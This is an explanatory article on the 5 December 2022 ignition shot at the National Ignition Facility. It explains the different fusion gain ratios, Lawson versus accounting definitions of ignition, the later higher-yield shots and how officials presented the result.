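# The 2022 fusion ignition shot at the National Ignition Facility and how to read headline milestones in fusion and AI

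## What fusion gain and ignition measure

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a 192-beam laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which the United States built mainly for nuclear weapons research. On 5 December 2022 its beams delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of light to a target about a centimetre tall, and the fuel inside released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its target received. Press coverage treated the result as a step toward power stations, although the facility drew about 300 MJ of electricity for the shot.

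Both comparisons are correct, and they differ only in the denominator. The same difficulty arises with other headline milestones, meaning firsts or records presented to the public as a single number and as progress toward a practical goal. Many of these are now AI results. Fusion is the easier case to start with because physicists have defined a separate ratio for each point where the input energy might be measured.

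### Fuel and confinement

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most laboratory experiments use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because that pair reacts faster at a given temperature than the alternatives. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electron-volts (MeV), so producing one megajoule takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ reactions. A neutron carries away 14.1 MeV, and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, carries the other 3.5 MeV. The neutron usually escapes the fuel. The alpha particle is electrically charged, so it collides with the surrounding fuel, stops nearby and heats it. Only the alpha particle's share of the energy, about a fifth of the total, can keep the fuel hot.

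Nuclei repel each other, and they fuse in useful numbers only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. Physicists quote these temperatures in kiloelectron-volts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. No solid wall can hold matter that hot. Gravity confines it in stars, and magnetic fields confine it in machines such as tokamaks. At NIF, only the fuel's own inertia holds it together. The compressed fuel takes a little time to fly apart, and the reactions have to happen within that time. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) tabulates five shots in which the burn lasted between about 75 and 140 trillionths of a second. The fuel has to be extraordinarily dense for enough reactions to happen in so short a time.

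### Indirect drive

NIF's laser beams enter through holes in the two ends of a hohlraum, a metal cylinder about 6 mm wide and 11 mm tall, and strike its inner wall. The wall, gold over depleted uranium, heats up and fills the cylinder with X-rays at a temperature of about 0.3 keV. This method is called indirect drive because the beams produce X-rays instead of hitting the fuel capsule itself, as they do in direct drive.

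The capsule, a hollow sphere of dense carbon about 2 mm across, hangs at the centre of the hohlraum. A layer of frozen deuterium and tritium lines its inside, and a thin vapour of the same fuel fills the middle. The X-rays blast material off the outer surface, and the recoil drives the rest inward like a rocket. *How ignition and target gain > 1 was achieved in inertial fusion* (Hurricane, 2023) puts the pressure driving the shell at roughly 150 million atmospheres. The shell reaches 380 to 400 km a second.

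When the shell stops converging, the frozen fuel has become 1,000 to 2,000 times denser and the vapour at the centre, called the hot spot, has reached 4 to 6 keV. Fusion begins in the hot spot. According to Hurricane, 70 to 80% of the alpha particles stop there and raise its temperature. The others heat the inner face of the cold layer and boil fuel off it, which adds mass to the hot spot. If this heating exceeds the losses, the burn spreads outward into the dense fuel and the temperature climbs well past 10 keV, until the pressure blows everything apart. In a successful shot, the laser has to heat only the centre, and fusion energy heats the rest of the fuel.

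Each stage loses much of the energy. In Hurricane's account, about 3 MJ of infrared light arrives just outside the target chamber and becomes about 2 MJ of ultraviolet light. The capsule absorbs around 250 kilojoules (kJ) of X-rays, and only some 20 kJ reaches the fuel, about 1% of the energy of the light that entered the hohlraum.

### The gain ratios

The energy at each stage in that chain can be used as a denominator. In four of the five ratios below, the numerator is the yield, the fusion energy released by one shot. The December 2022 values for fuel, capsule and target gain come from Abu-Shawareb et al., and the wall-plug value comes from simple division.

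| Ratio | Formula | Boundary | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | yield ÷ compression work done on the fuel | the fuel | about 173 |
| Capsule gain | yield ÷ X-ray energy absorbed by the capsule | the capsule | 12 |
| Target gain | yield ÷ laser energy delivered to the target | hohlraum and capsule together | 1.5 |
| Wall-plug gain | yield ÷ electricity drawn for the shot | the whole facility | about 0.01 |
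| Engineering gain | electricity generated ÷ electricity used to drive the fusion | a power plant, turbines included | none: NIF generates no electricity |

The same shot therefore has a gain of 173 or of one hundredth, depending on the definition. Fuel gain describes the plasma physics at the centre. It is also the least certain number in the table, because physicists can't measure the compression work directly and must infer it from neutron and X-ray measurements. Hurricane's talk, given eleven months before the paper appeared, reported a fuel gain of about 160.

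Target gain can be determined more reliably, since NIF measures its laser energy with calorimeters. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call the same quantity scientific gain and define scientific breakeven as a value of one. They prefer it to fuel gain for judging how much physics risk remains in a fusion concept, because its energy input includes the energy lost to reflected laser light and to X-rays that miss the capsule. Target gain excludes losses within the laser itself, so a laser that wasted twice as much electricity would give the same target gain.

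Wall-plug gain compares the fusion yield with the electricity used to run the laser. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flights, for a wall-plug gain of one. A plant at that gain would still generate less electricity than it used, because the yield arrives as heat and fast neutrons, and turbines lose more than half of the heat energy when they convert it to electricity.

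Engineering gain counts that last loss as well. For a laser plant whose main consumer of electricity is the laser, it works out as

engineering gain = conversion efficiency × laser efficiency × (target gain + 1)

where laser efficiency is the laser energy delivered to the target divided by the electricity used to produce it. The "+ 1" is there because the laser light also ends up as heat that the turbines can use.

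The formula can be applied to an illustrative reference plant that fires 2.5 MJ laser pulses ten times a second, with a laser efficiency of 10%, a target gain of 100, and turbines that convert 40% of the heat to electricity. Wurzel and Hsu list both efficiencies as typical for laser fusion, and they expect a practical laser plant to need a target gain of at least about 100. Each pulse uses 25 MJ of electricity and yields 250 MJ of fusion energy. The turbines generate 101 MJ of electricity from that yield and the 2.5 MJ of laser light, so the engineering gain is 101 ÷ 25, or about 4. At a target gain of 24, the same plant would generate just enough electricity to run its own laser. The firing rate affects how much power the plant produces but not its engineering gain.

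Definitions of engineering gain differ, so published values may not be directly comparable. Wurzel and Hsu subtract the plant's own power consumption from its output before dividing, so their value for this plant would be about 3, with break-even at zero.

The gain needed for net electricity depends on a machine's efficiency, so a target gain of one has no special significance. Wurzel and Hsu describe a hypothetical machine that turns 90% of its electricity into heating, recovers 95% of all the energy that comes out, and would deliver net electricity at a scientific gain of only 0.5. Lasers are far less efficient, so laser fusion needs a much higher gain than its rivals. Wurzel and Hsu put the requirement for magnetic machines at about 20. A headline "gain of ten" would therefore mean something quite different for a tokamak and for a laser.

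### Two meanings of ignition

The word "ignition" has a physical sense and an accounting sense, and NIF reached them sixteen months apart.

The physical sense of ignition goes back to the British physicist John Lawson, who in 1955 worked out when fusion fuel could keep itself hot. Alpha particles heat the fuel, and the fuel loses energy by radiating X-rays. Both rates grow with the square of the density, so temperature alone determines which is larger. For deuterium and tritium, the heating overtakes the radiation at 4.3 keV, about 50 million °C. Below that temperature, the fuel cannot ignite however much it is compressed.

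Temperature alone is not enough, because the fuel also has to stay together for long enough. Take a hot spot of density *n* and temperature *T* that lasts for a time *τ*. In the simplest model it ignites if the alpha particles deposit at least as much energy in that time as the hot spot already contains:

¼ *n*² ⟨σv⟩ *ε* *τ* ≥ 3*nT*, which gives *nτ* ≥ 12*T* ÷ (⟨σv⟩ *ε*)

Here ⟨σv⟩ is the rate at which the nuclei react at that temperature, and *ε* is the energy of one alpha particle, 3.5 MeV. A higher density can make up for a shorter time, so a thin plasma that lasts for seconds and a dense one that lasts for trillionths of a second can both meet the condition.

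For real implosions under NIF's conditions, Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, triple the threshold, using a criterion from Christopherson and colleagues. By the moment of peak fusion, only about half of the alpha particles have given up their energy, but they must already have deposited 1.4 times the hot spot's own energy for the burn to spread into the cold fuel. Hot spots also lose heat by conduction and expansion. Ignition in the Lawson sense means that self-heating exceeds all these losses combined, causing a runaway rise in temperature.

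Ignition is often confused with a weaker condition called a "burning plasma", in which the alpha particles supply more energy to the fuel than compression did. Since alpha particles carry a fifth of the yield, this corresponds to a fuel gain above 5. NIF had produced burning plasmas by early 2021, in shots with a target gain of around 0.09.

The accounting sense of ignition dates from 1997, when a National Academies committee reviewed the plans for NIF. The committee defined ignition as "fusion energy output greater than laser energy incident on the target assembly", counting the hohlraum as part of the assembly. This means a target gain above one, and the Department of Energy later adopted the definition. According to Wurzel and Hsu's 2021 paper, the committee was responding to a lack of consensus about what the word meant. Its definition appears in a footnote to a sentence that uses ignition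 in nearly Lawson's sense, as a state in which the first fusion energy sets off further fusion before the fuel flies apart.

Lawson's criterion and the Academy's can give different results because Lawson's concerns the energy balance of the hot spot, which holds tens of kilojoules, while the Academy's concerns the laser pulse, which holds about two thousand. Since only around a hundredth of the laser energy reaches the fuel, target gain is roughly fuel gain divided by 100. Fuel can therefore ignite and return 70 times the work done on it but still release less energy than the laser delivered. This happened in the August 2021 shot, which had a fuel gain of 73 and a target gain of 0.72. The shot scored 2.8 on the version of Lawson's criterion that Abu-Shawareb et al. use, where anything above 1 counts as ignition. They report that it also met every other version, so the conclusion that it ignited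 doesn't depend on the choice of formula.

An ignited shot still needs a longer or more thorough burn to reach a target gain above one. About 1.8% of the fuel fused in August 2021 and 4.3% in December 2022. After ignition, the yield depends on how far the burn spreads before the fuel disperses.

Magnetic machines can do the reverse and reach a target gain above one without ignition in the Lawson sense, because their fuel absorbs around 90% of the heating energy. Wurzel and Hsu consider this practically impossible for laser fusion. Only a hundredth of the laser energy reaches the fuel, so breakeven requires a fuel gain of 100 or more, which only a runaway burn can produce.

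Both definitions of ignition are reasonable. Lawson's marks a physical change in how the fuel behaves, whereas nothing changes in the plasma when target gain passes one, and an implosion just above that line would fall below it in a slightly leakier hohlraum. But once the fuel has ignited, Lawson-type measures stop being useful, and target gain is the better measure of a shot. Wurzel and Hsu point out in their 2025 update that the triple product of density, temperature and time, the usual measure of progress in fusion, falls in NIF's best shots because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner.

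### What NIF is for

The 1997 committee was reviewing part of a weapons programme. The United States began a moratorium on nuclear test explosions in 1992, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* recounts, and the Department of Energy needed other ways to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. NIF creates temperatures and pressures like those in a detonating weapon, so weapons scientists can test their computer models against experiments there. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls the facility "a crucial element of stockpile stewardship", the official name for maintaining warheads without full-scale tests. The committee expected NIF to contribute to that work whether or not it achieved ignition. Its designers chose the laser and the target for the best chance of ignition, and Abu-Shawareb et al. state that neither was optimised to produce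 net energy.

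## What the December 2022 shot did, and the shots since

### The August 2021 shot

On 8 August 2021, NIF delivered 1.89 MJ of laser light to a target, and the fuel released 1.3 MJ. Its target gain was 0.72, and it was the first shot in any laboratory to meet the Lawson criterion for ignition. A similar shot that February had used slightly more laser energy and yielded only 0.17 MJ.

Abu-Shawareb et al. list the changes the team made in between, none of which looks large enough to multiply the yield by eight. The team narrowed the hohlraum's entrance holes from 3.65 to 3.1 mm so that fewer X-rays leaked out, and used the saved energy to drive the capsule for longer. They reduced the width of the tube that feeds fuel into the capsule from 5 to 2 micrometres. They also used capsules with far fewer pits and voids, and moved three diagnostic windows in the hohlraum wall to even out the X-rays.

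Small changes matter this much because a hot spot close to the ignition threshold heats itself only slightly faster than it cools, and the heating has only about a ten-billionth of a second to run away. A slightly better or worse start therefore makes a large difference in yield.

The handicaps showed up in the next shots. After the August 2021 shot, the team fired five similar implosions, and they fell short of it. The design was the same, but the laser pulses and capsules varied slightly from shot to shot in ways nobody could yet control. Abu-Shawareb et al. attribute the shortfall to two effects.

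Asymmetry could cut the yield by a factor of about two. If the X-rays push harder on one side, or the capsule wall is slightly thicker there, the shell implodes unevenly and some of its energy goes into moving the fuel sideways instead of squeezing it. Mixing reduced the yield more, by up to a factor of about five. Pits in the capsule's surface, specks of debris and the fill tube all create small ripples, which grow during the implosion until capsule material breaks through into the hot spot. The carbon and tungsten in that material radiate X-rays much more strongly than hydrogen does, so they cool the fuel just when it has to heat up.

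### A thicker capsule and a longer pulse

The team couldn't make perfect capsules, so it looked for a design that would tolerate imperfect ones. Simulations suggested a thicker capsule and more laser energy. A heavier shell holds the compressed fuel together for longer, which gives the burn more time to spread, but it takes more energy to reach the same speed. There was a real risk that capsule material would mix into the fuel and heat it too early. Warm fuel is harder to compress, so this could cancel much of the benefit.

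Getting the extra laser energy took years, mainly because NIF's shots damage its own optics. Each shot throws debris back at the last pieces of glass before the target chamber. Each beam already had two shields against this debris, a disposable one and a more valuable one behind it. In 2021, engineers began sliding a third shield, made of fused silica, between the two (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). With this shield on 128 of the 192 beams, and metal plates protecting some of the lower beams, NIF could raise its laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ by September 2022 without wearing out optics faster than its workshops could repair them.

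Peak power stayed at 440 trillion watts, again for fear of damage, so the additional energy came from making the pulse longer by roughly a third of a billionth of a second. The new capsule's wall was about 86 micrometres thick, 6 micrometres (7%) thicker than in August 2021. The capsule also contained about 1.2 times as much tungsten, which stops the most penetrating X-rays before they reach the fuel. In the simulations, these changes raised the fuel's areal density (its density multiplied by its thickness) by 15 to 20%. A higher areal density lets more of the fuel burn before it flies apart.

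A longer pulse has its own drawback. As the hohlraum wall heats up, it throws off plasma that eventually gets in the way of the inner beams, which have to cross the cylinder to reach the wall near its middle. The capsule then gets too little drive around its waist. NIF's physicists compensate with a small difference in wavelength between the inner and outer beams, which makes the plasma pass energy from one set to the other where they cross.

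The first test of the new design, in September 2022, did slightly worse than its predecessor. It yielded 1.2 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a target gain of 0.57, and images showed a flattened hot spot. This was partly because the operators had cautiously limited the wavelength shift. Simulations adjusted to match that shot suggested a rounder implosion would yield at least 2.5 times as much, and a separate computer forecast gave the next attempt a significant chance of passing breakeven.

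On 5 December the team fired the same design again, with a retuned pulse and a larger transfer of energy between the beams. Abu-Shawareb et al. report a yield of 3.1 ± 0.16 MJ and a target gain of 1.5.

### Measuring the yield

Each reaction between deuterium and tritium releases one neutron, so counting the neutrons gives the yield. NIF counts them in two ways. In a magnetic recoil spectrometer, neutrons knock charged particles out of a thin foil, and a magnet sorts those particles by energy. Zirconium foils elsewhere around the target become radioactive when fast neutrons hit them, and their radioactivity shows how many arrived. Physicists had calibrated both instruments absolutely, so the count doesn't depend on a simulation of the implosion.

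It does need one correction. Some neutrons collide with the dense fuel and the remains of the shell on their way out and lose energy, so they drop out of the main peak at 13 to 15 MeV. The team estimates how many from the "down-scattered ratio", the number of neutrons between 10 and 12 MeV divided by the number in the main peak:

total neutrons = neutrons in the main peak × e^(4 × down-scattered ratio)

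In the December shot the ratio was 2.83%, so the correction added about 12%, for a total of (1.12 ± 0.06) × 10¹⁸ neutrons. At 17.6 MeV per reaction, that is 3.16 MJ, in line with the 3.15 MJ that Livermore announced and the paper's less precise 3.1 MJ.

The error of about 5% comes mostly from instrument calibration, so counting more neutrons would not shrink it. The shot would have missed breakeven only if the measured yield were too high by more than 1 MJ, over six times the stated error.

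As a check, the team also measured the hohlraum's X-ray glow, which brightens when a strong burn reheats it. The extra glow was consistent with a yield of 3.1 MJ. Because the team had calibrated this method on the yields of earlier shots, it could have revealed an error in the December count but not one shared by all the counts.

The team also lowered the reported laser energies by a few percent because neutrons had disturbed the calorimeters that measure them. This correction raises the gain slightly. About 48 kJ of the laser light, or 2%, scattered back out of the hohlraum. The target gain of 1.5 already accounts for this loss.

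### Where the energy went

Abu-Shawareb et al. compare the December shot with earlier ones in a table. The columns below show a February 2021 shot from before ignition was achieved, the first shot to ignite by the Lawson criterion, the September test and the December shot.

| | February 2021 | August 2021 | September 2022 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser energy (MJ) | 1.93 | 1.89 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
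| Yield (MJ) | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 1.3 ± 0.07 | 1.2 ± 0.06 | 3.1 ± 0.16 |
| Fuel temperature (keV) | 5.7 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| Energy in the hot spot (kJ) | 15 | 54 | 53 | 118 |
| Fuel burned (%) | 0.24 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 4.33 |
| Fuel gain | 9.8 | 73 | 66 | 173 |
| Capsule gain | 0.75 | 5.8 | about 5 | 12 |
| Target gain | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.5 |

Dividing the yield by the fuel gain gives the work the implosion did on the fuel, which is 17 or 18 kJ in every column. The laser and the hohlraum squeezed the fuel about equally hard in all four shots, within measurement error, yet the yield rose eighteenfold. Almost all of the increase arose inside the fuel once it had begun to burn. In February 2021 the hot spot held about as much energy as the compression had supplied, but in December 2022 it held more than six times as much, with the rest coming from alpha particles.

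A simple formula for the burn, which uses only the areal density and the temperature, supports this reading. It predicts that the December shot would burn 2 ± 0.25 times as large a share of its fuel as the August 2021 shot, and the measured ratio was about 2.3. Abu-Shawareb et al. conclude that nearly all of the exploding fuel was taking part in the burn, so the remaining limit was how soon it flew apart. Even so, more than 95% of the fuel went unburned. The capsule held 220 micrograms, which would have released over 70 MJ if all of it had fused.

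### The later ignition shots

One successful shot on a design this sensitive could have been luck, and the December capsule was poor in some ways. It had fewer surface pits than the August 2021 capsule (70 compared with 269), but its wall contained more than 400 specks of a tungsten compound, compared with 15 in the earlier capsule. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025), the team knew about the specks beforehand and suspected they would hurt the result.

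So it tried again with a cleaner capsule. On 30 July 2023, the same design and laser energy yielded 3.88 MJ. Another repeat that September reached a target gain of only about 1, and Livermore leaves it out of its list of ignitions. The same nominal design had now yielded about 2, 3.15 and 3.88 MJ. The yield still varied widely, but Power Technology quotes Annie Kritcher, the lead designer, as saying of shots with problems, "we can still get more than a megajoule of fusion energy." In 2021 a megajoule had been the team's best result, and losing half the yield had meant getting well under one.

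NIF next increased the laser energy, and on 30 October 2023 it fired 2.2 MJ at an ignition target for the first time, well above its original specification of 1.8 MJ. *NIF achieves record laser energy* (2023) reported a yield of 3.4 MJ, less than the July shot had produced with 2.05 MJ. The stronger laser raised the yield to 5.2 MJ on 10 February 2024. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) argues that higher laser energy also makes the results less variable, which matters when a shot is meant to irradiate something with its neutrons.

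The largest improvement since then has come from changing how tungsten is distributed in the capsule. In the older capsules, it sat in a layer with sharp edges. Simulations showed that the abrupt density changes there could set off the instabilities that mix the shell into the fuel. In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises from zero and falls again smoothly over about 6 micrometres. The first shot of this kind, in February 2025, yielded 5.0 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a figure R&D World also gives. That yield was 30% higher than the July 2023 repeat's.

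The team fired the improved design again on 7 April 2025, and it yielded 8.6 MJ. A Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), says the hot spot reached 20.1 keV, and its headline credits the smoother tungsten profile with raising the yield 2.2 times. The April yield was 2.2 times that of the July 2023 shot, but the tungsten alone probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the first shot with the new profile showed an increase of only 30%. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report for 2025 attributes the jump from 5.0 to 8.6 MJ to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Two shots are not enough to separate these causes. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, NIF's director, Gordon Brunton (2026), writes that the new capsules appear more forgiving of mixing and that most ignition campaigns now favour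 them.

The table lists the shots that Livermore counts as ignition in the Academy's sense, together with the near miss of September 2023.

| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Yield (MJ) | Target gain | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 | First target gain above one |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 | Same design, cleaner capsule |
| September 2023 | – | – | about 1 | Same design, not counted as an ignition |
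| 8 October 2023 | – | 2.4 | – | |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 | First ignition shot at 2.2 MJ |
| 10 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 | |
| November 2024 | – | – | – | |
| 23 February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 | Smooth tungsten profile |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 | Same design, better target and laser delivery |
| 22 June 2025 | – | 2.4 | – | Hohlraum with windows |
| 1 October 2025 | – | 3.6 | – | Plutonium samples exposed to neutrons |

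Sources disagree on some details. For the April 2025 shot, the annual report gives 2.08 MJ of laser energy and a gain of 4.13, the figures used in the table, while Brunton's slides give 2.05 MJ and 4.2. Both give the same yield, and their laser energies differ by 1.5%. Dates can differ by a day because NIF labels a shot by the day its countdown began, so the shot of 5 December 2022 is labelled N221204. For the 5.2 MJ shot, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) gives 12 February and the annual report gives 10 February. The yield of 2.4 MJ for 8 October 2023 comes from TechSpot, a trade publication.

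The total is also slightly uncertain. Livermore counted eight ignitions by late May 2025, and the June and October shots bring the number to ten. One of the eight is most likely the November 2024 shot, which Livermore labels on a chart of its progress. The American Physical Society's conference press release *Lighting a Star on Earth* (2025) says NIF has repeated ignition ten times since the first, which would make eleven. A total of ten fits the other sources better.

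The table lists only successful shots, so it can't give a success rate, but it does show where the higher yields came from. Between December 2022 and April 2025, the yield rose 2.7 times while the laser energy rose by 1.5%. The 2.2 MJ shots used the most laser energy, but none of them holds the record for yield or gain. The higher yields came from burning more of the fuel, with the share rising from about 4% to nearly 12%. *Quantum effects in plasmas*, a review from April 2026, still gives 8.6 MJ as the record yield. It puts the fuel gain of that shot at about 400, because the energy reaching the fuel remained around 20 kJ.

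The two shots from early 2025 also show that the team cannot yet control everything that affects the yield. They used the same design and almost the same laser energy, but the second released 70% more energy than the first. Livermore and its suppliers already inspect the entire surface of about 30 candidate capsules a week and pass only the best to the next stage of a process that takes months. In February 2026, Vincent Tang, who oversees NIF, told its users that ignition shots "are never going to be easy" because each one tries to push the boundaries (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*).

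### Putting ignition to use

The last two shots in the table had lower yields than the record, but their teams had goals other than yield. In June 2025 a group led by Los Alamos National Laboratory, another U.S. weapons laboratory, cut windows into the hohlraum so that X-rays from the burning fuel could escape and strike test materials. Weapons scientists want to know how such materials absorb radiation and how it flows through them.

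The windows could easily have prevented ignition, since they let out energy and disturb the symmetry of the drive. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025) gives the yield as 2.4 ± 0.09 MJ, enough for ignition. The team published the result in a journal in 2026. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben*, a Hungarian news report on the paper, puts the power of the escaping X-rays at tens of trillions of watts. The physicists now want to make the windows more transparent and attach experiments directly to them.

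This is stronger evidence of reliability than another record would have been. In 2021 the team could not repeat its best shot with an unmodified target, and four years later a different group ignited fuel in a hohlraum with holes in its side. But it was one shot, and it yielded less than a third of what the unmodified design had produced in April.

On 1 October 2025 Livermore exposed gram quantities of weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons from a 3.6 MJ shot. Some samples came from the core of an old W87-0 warhead and others from a newly made core for its successor, the W87-1. The experiment tested whether the new material would survive the neutrons from a nearby nuclear explosion. The shot's purpose in this work is to produce neutrons, so the cost of electricity hardly matters.

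### The laser in 2026

By February 2026 NIF could no longer fire at the energy of its best shots. Debris had been damaging the final optics faster than planned, so as a precaution the operators had lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ, about what the laser delivered in August 2021. Brunton blames delays in funding NIF's maintenance, which left known weaknesses in place for too long.

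The trouble is worst in 32 of the 192 beamlines, which enter through the upper part of the chamber at the steeper angles. Each beam's final optics sit in a module weighing about a ton at the edge of the target chamber. Crews exchange the glass regularly, but nobody had serviced the modules themselves until 2024, by which time they had about 20 years of wear. Brunton reported in February that his staff were halfway through the 32 worst. He planned to return to 2.05 MJ in the last quarter of the fiscal year, between July and September 2026, and to decide during the following year whether the optics could withstand 2.2 MJ again.

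The repairs take time away from experiments, because every exchange so far has needed engineers outside normal hours and NIF has had to move maintenance to midweek. The other 160 modules will take several more years. Work on the amplifiers starts in fiscal year 2027, and Brunton expects to finish the whole refurbishment by 2031 if funding arrives. Parts of the facility also need hardening against the radiation from its own high-yield shots.

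The limit also delays the most obvious next experiment. Livermore's physicists have tested the smooth tungsten profile at around 2.05 MJ, and have separately used 2.2 MJ to drive heavier capsules, which implode more slowly but hold together for longer. They intend to combine the two approaches. Once the present laser is restored, Brunton plans to reach a yield of 10 MJ or more with it.

Beyond that, Livermore wants to raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ. The upgrade would add laser glass to slots that NIF's builders left empty in the amplifiers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme, approved the conceptual design in April 2026. Brunton expects that, with adequate funding, the upgraded laser will operate from 2032 and produce yields above 30 MJ. NNSA (2026) illustrates the case for the upgrade with a chart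 in which 20% more laser energy produces 300% more fusion energy.

Those yields are projections from simulations. Kritcher's designers first considered laser powers of up to 600 trillion watts, but concerns about optics damage have limited the approved designs to 450 trillion, close to what NIF already uses. As in 2022, the extra energy would have to come from a longer pulse. The physics of the threshold gives good reason to expect a disproportionate increase in yield, and such increases have happened at NIF before. But the first shot at 2.2 MJ yielded less than its predecessor at 2.05 MJ, and the stronger laser improved the yield only on a further attempt. A yield of 30 MJ would mean a target gain between 11 and 12, about a ninth of what the reference plant needs, and would equal only a tenth of the electricity the facility draws for a shot.

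## Three readings of the announcement

The Department of Energy announced the result at its Washington headquarters on 13 December 2022, eight days after the shot. Between them, the five officials who spoke described it as a step toward clean electricity, the start of decades of engineering, and a gain for the nuclear weapons programme. Commentators have since turned each description into a separate reading of the shot.

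### The press conference

Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, spoke first. She defined ignition as "creating more energy from fusion reactions than the energy used to start the process" (Rev, *U.S. Officials Announce Major Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Transcript*, 2022). She put national security first among the benefits, then said the result brought the country "one significant step closer to the possibility of zero carbon abundant fusion energy". She also called it a huge step toward President Biden's goal of commercial fusion within a decade.

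Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, had worked on one of Livermore's lasers as a summer student in 1978. She compared the fusion energy with the laser energy and used the term "scientific energy breakeven". Jill Hruby, who headed the NNSA, and Marvin Adams, who ran its defence programmes, talked mostly about warheads. Hruby described the energy side of the result as "the first tentative steps" toward a clean source. Adams gave the only figures for the shot in the prepared speeches: "About two megajoules in, about three megajoules out." Kim Budil, Livermore's director, spoke last and said the forecasts before the shot had put the chance of a target gain greater than one at above 50%.

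None of the five mentioned the facility's electricity use in their speeches. The subject came up about 26 minutes after Granholm began, when a reporter asked how much "wall plug energy" the shot had taken. Budil answered that the laser drew about 300 MJ to deliver 2 MJ, which had produced 3 MJ. She added that Livermore's calculations suggested a larger system could yield hundreds of megajoules a shot, "but we're very distant from that right now". The US Department of Energy's press release, *DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition* (2022), gives the 2.05 MJ delivered and the 3.15 MJ produced but omits the 300 MJ drawn, although it says that affordable fusion power still needs many advances.

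Victor Gilinsky (2024), a former US nuclear regulator writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained that Granholm had left out the energy needed to make the beams. Her speech did omit it, but Budil gave the figure at the press conference as soon as somebody asked. The problem was the phrase "the energy used to start the process", which could mean either the laser light or the electricity used to produce it.

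The officials also announced the result before any journal had reviewed it. Budil said the team had spent the week analysing its data and had brought in outside experts to check the numbers. According to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022), Mark Herrmann, who directed weapons physics and design at Livermore, would have preferred to publish in a journal first. But he said the news was sure to leak and it was important that reporters got it right.

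### Fusion power is nearer

Until December 2022, anyone funding laser fusion had to allow for the possibility that no laser could get more energy out of a target than it put in. The shot removed that risk. When a reporter asked Granholm how the technology would scale up, she replied, "This demonstrates it can be done", and said companies could now work on more efficient lasers and better capsules. She also said private investment in fusion had reached nearly $3 billion in the previous year. Her department had offered another $50 million that September for partnerships to design pilot plants.

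Charles Schumer, the Senate majority leader, went further in the press release, saying the country was "on the precipice of a future no longer reliant on fossil fuels". The laboratory's article called the shot a "potentially world-changing breakthrough for fusion energy" and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. Wurzel and Hsu reserve that comparison for a wall-plug gain of one, about a hundred times what the shot achieved.

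Some who make this argument are more careful and concede that the shot released little energy. The Bulwark's *Here's Why the Fusion Breakthrough—Decades in the Making—Matters* is subtitled "A tiny amount of energy but a very big deal", and it dismisses the "killjoys" who answered the first headlines by pointing to the distance still to go. This view has lasted. Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bringing fusion energy to the grid* describes commercial fusion as "closer than ever before", citing NIF's records, better superconducting magnets, and Google's and Microsoft's contracts to buy electricity from fusion startups. The Livermore laboratory's press list, LLNL's *In the News* (2025), includes an October 2025 story that calls fusion power "a matter of when, not if" and dates the turning point to the 2022 shot.

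The weak point is that the ten-year goal and the December shot mostly concern different machines. A reporter asked at the time how a one-decade goal fitted with Budil's estimate of several decades. Budil replied that there were two approaches to commercial fusion, and that the magnetic one was further along in the technology a power plant needs. *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022), a report by the American Institute of Physics, likewise describes venture capital as flowing into magnetic fusion. The administration had announced its "bold decadal vision" in the spring before the shot, and the department was aiming for a pilot plant and commercial deployment in the 2030s.

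So the shot could speed up the administration's plan only indirectly. Some knowledge carries over. Budil mentioned plasma science, diagnostics and materials that can survive near a fusion reaction, and Tammy Ma, who led Livermore's work on fusion energy, told the technical panel that a win for either approach was a win for both. But a burning capsule at NIF doesn't show whether a tokamak will work. Any large effect on magnetic fusion would have to come through money and enthusiasm, and its size would depend more on investors than on physics.

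### A scientific question answered, and decades of engineering

Budil was more cautious than Granholm. "This is one igniting capsule, one time," she told the first reporter who asked about commercial use. A power plant would need a robust laser that could ignite many capsules a minute. She thought this would probably take decades, though not the five or six that people in the field used to quote, and that "a few decades of research on the underlying technologies" might make it possible to build a plant. She also cautioned that NIF itself would not be plugged into the grid. Its laser uses 1980s technology, and its purpose had been to find out whether a capsule would ignite at all, since laser power plants would have no future if it did not.

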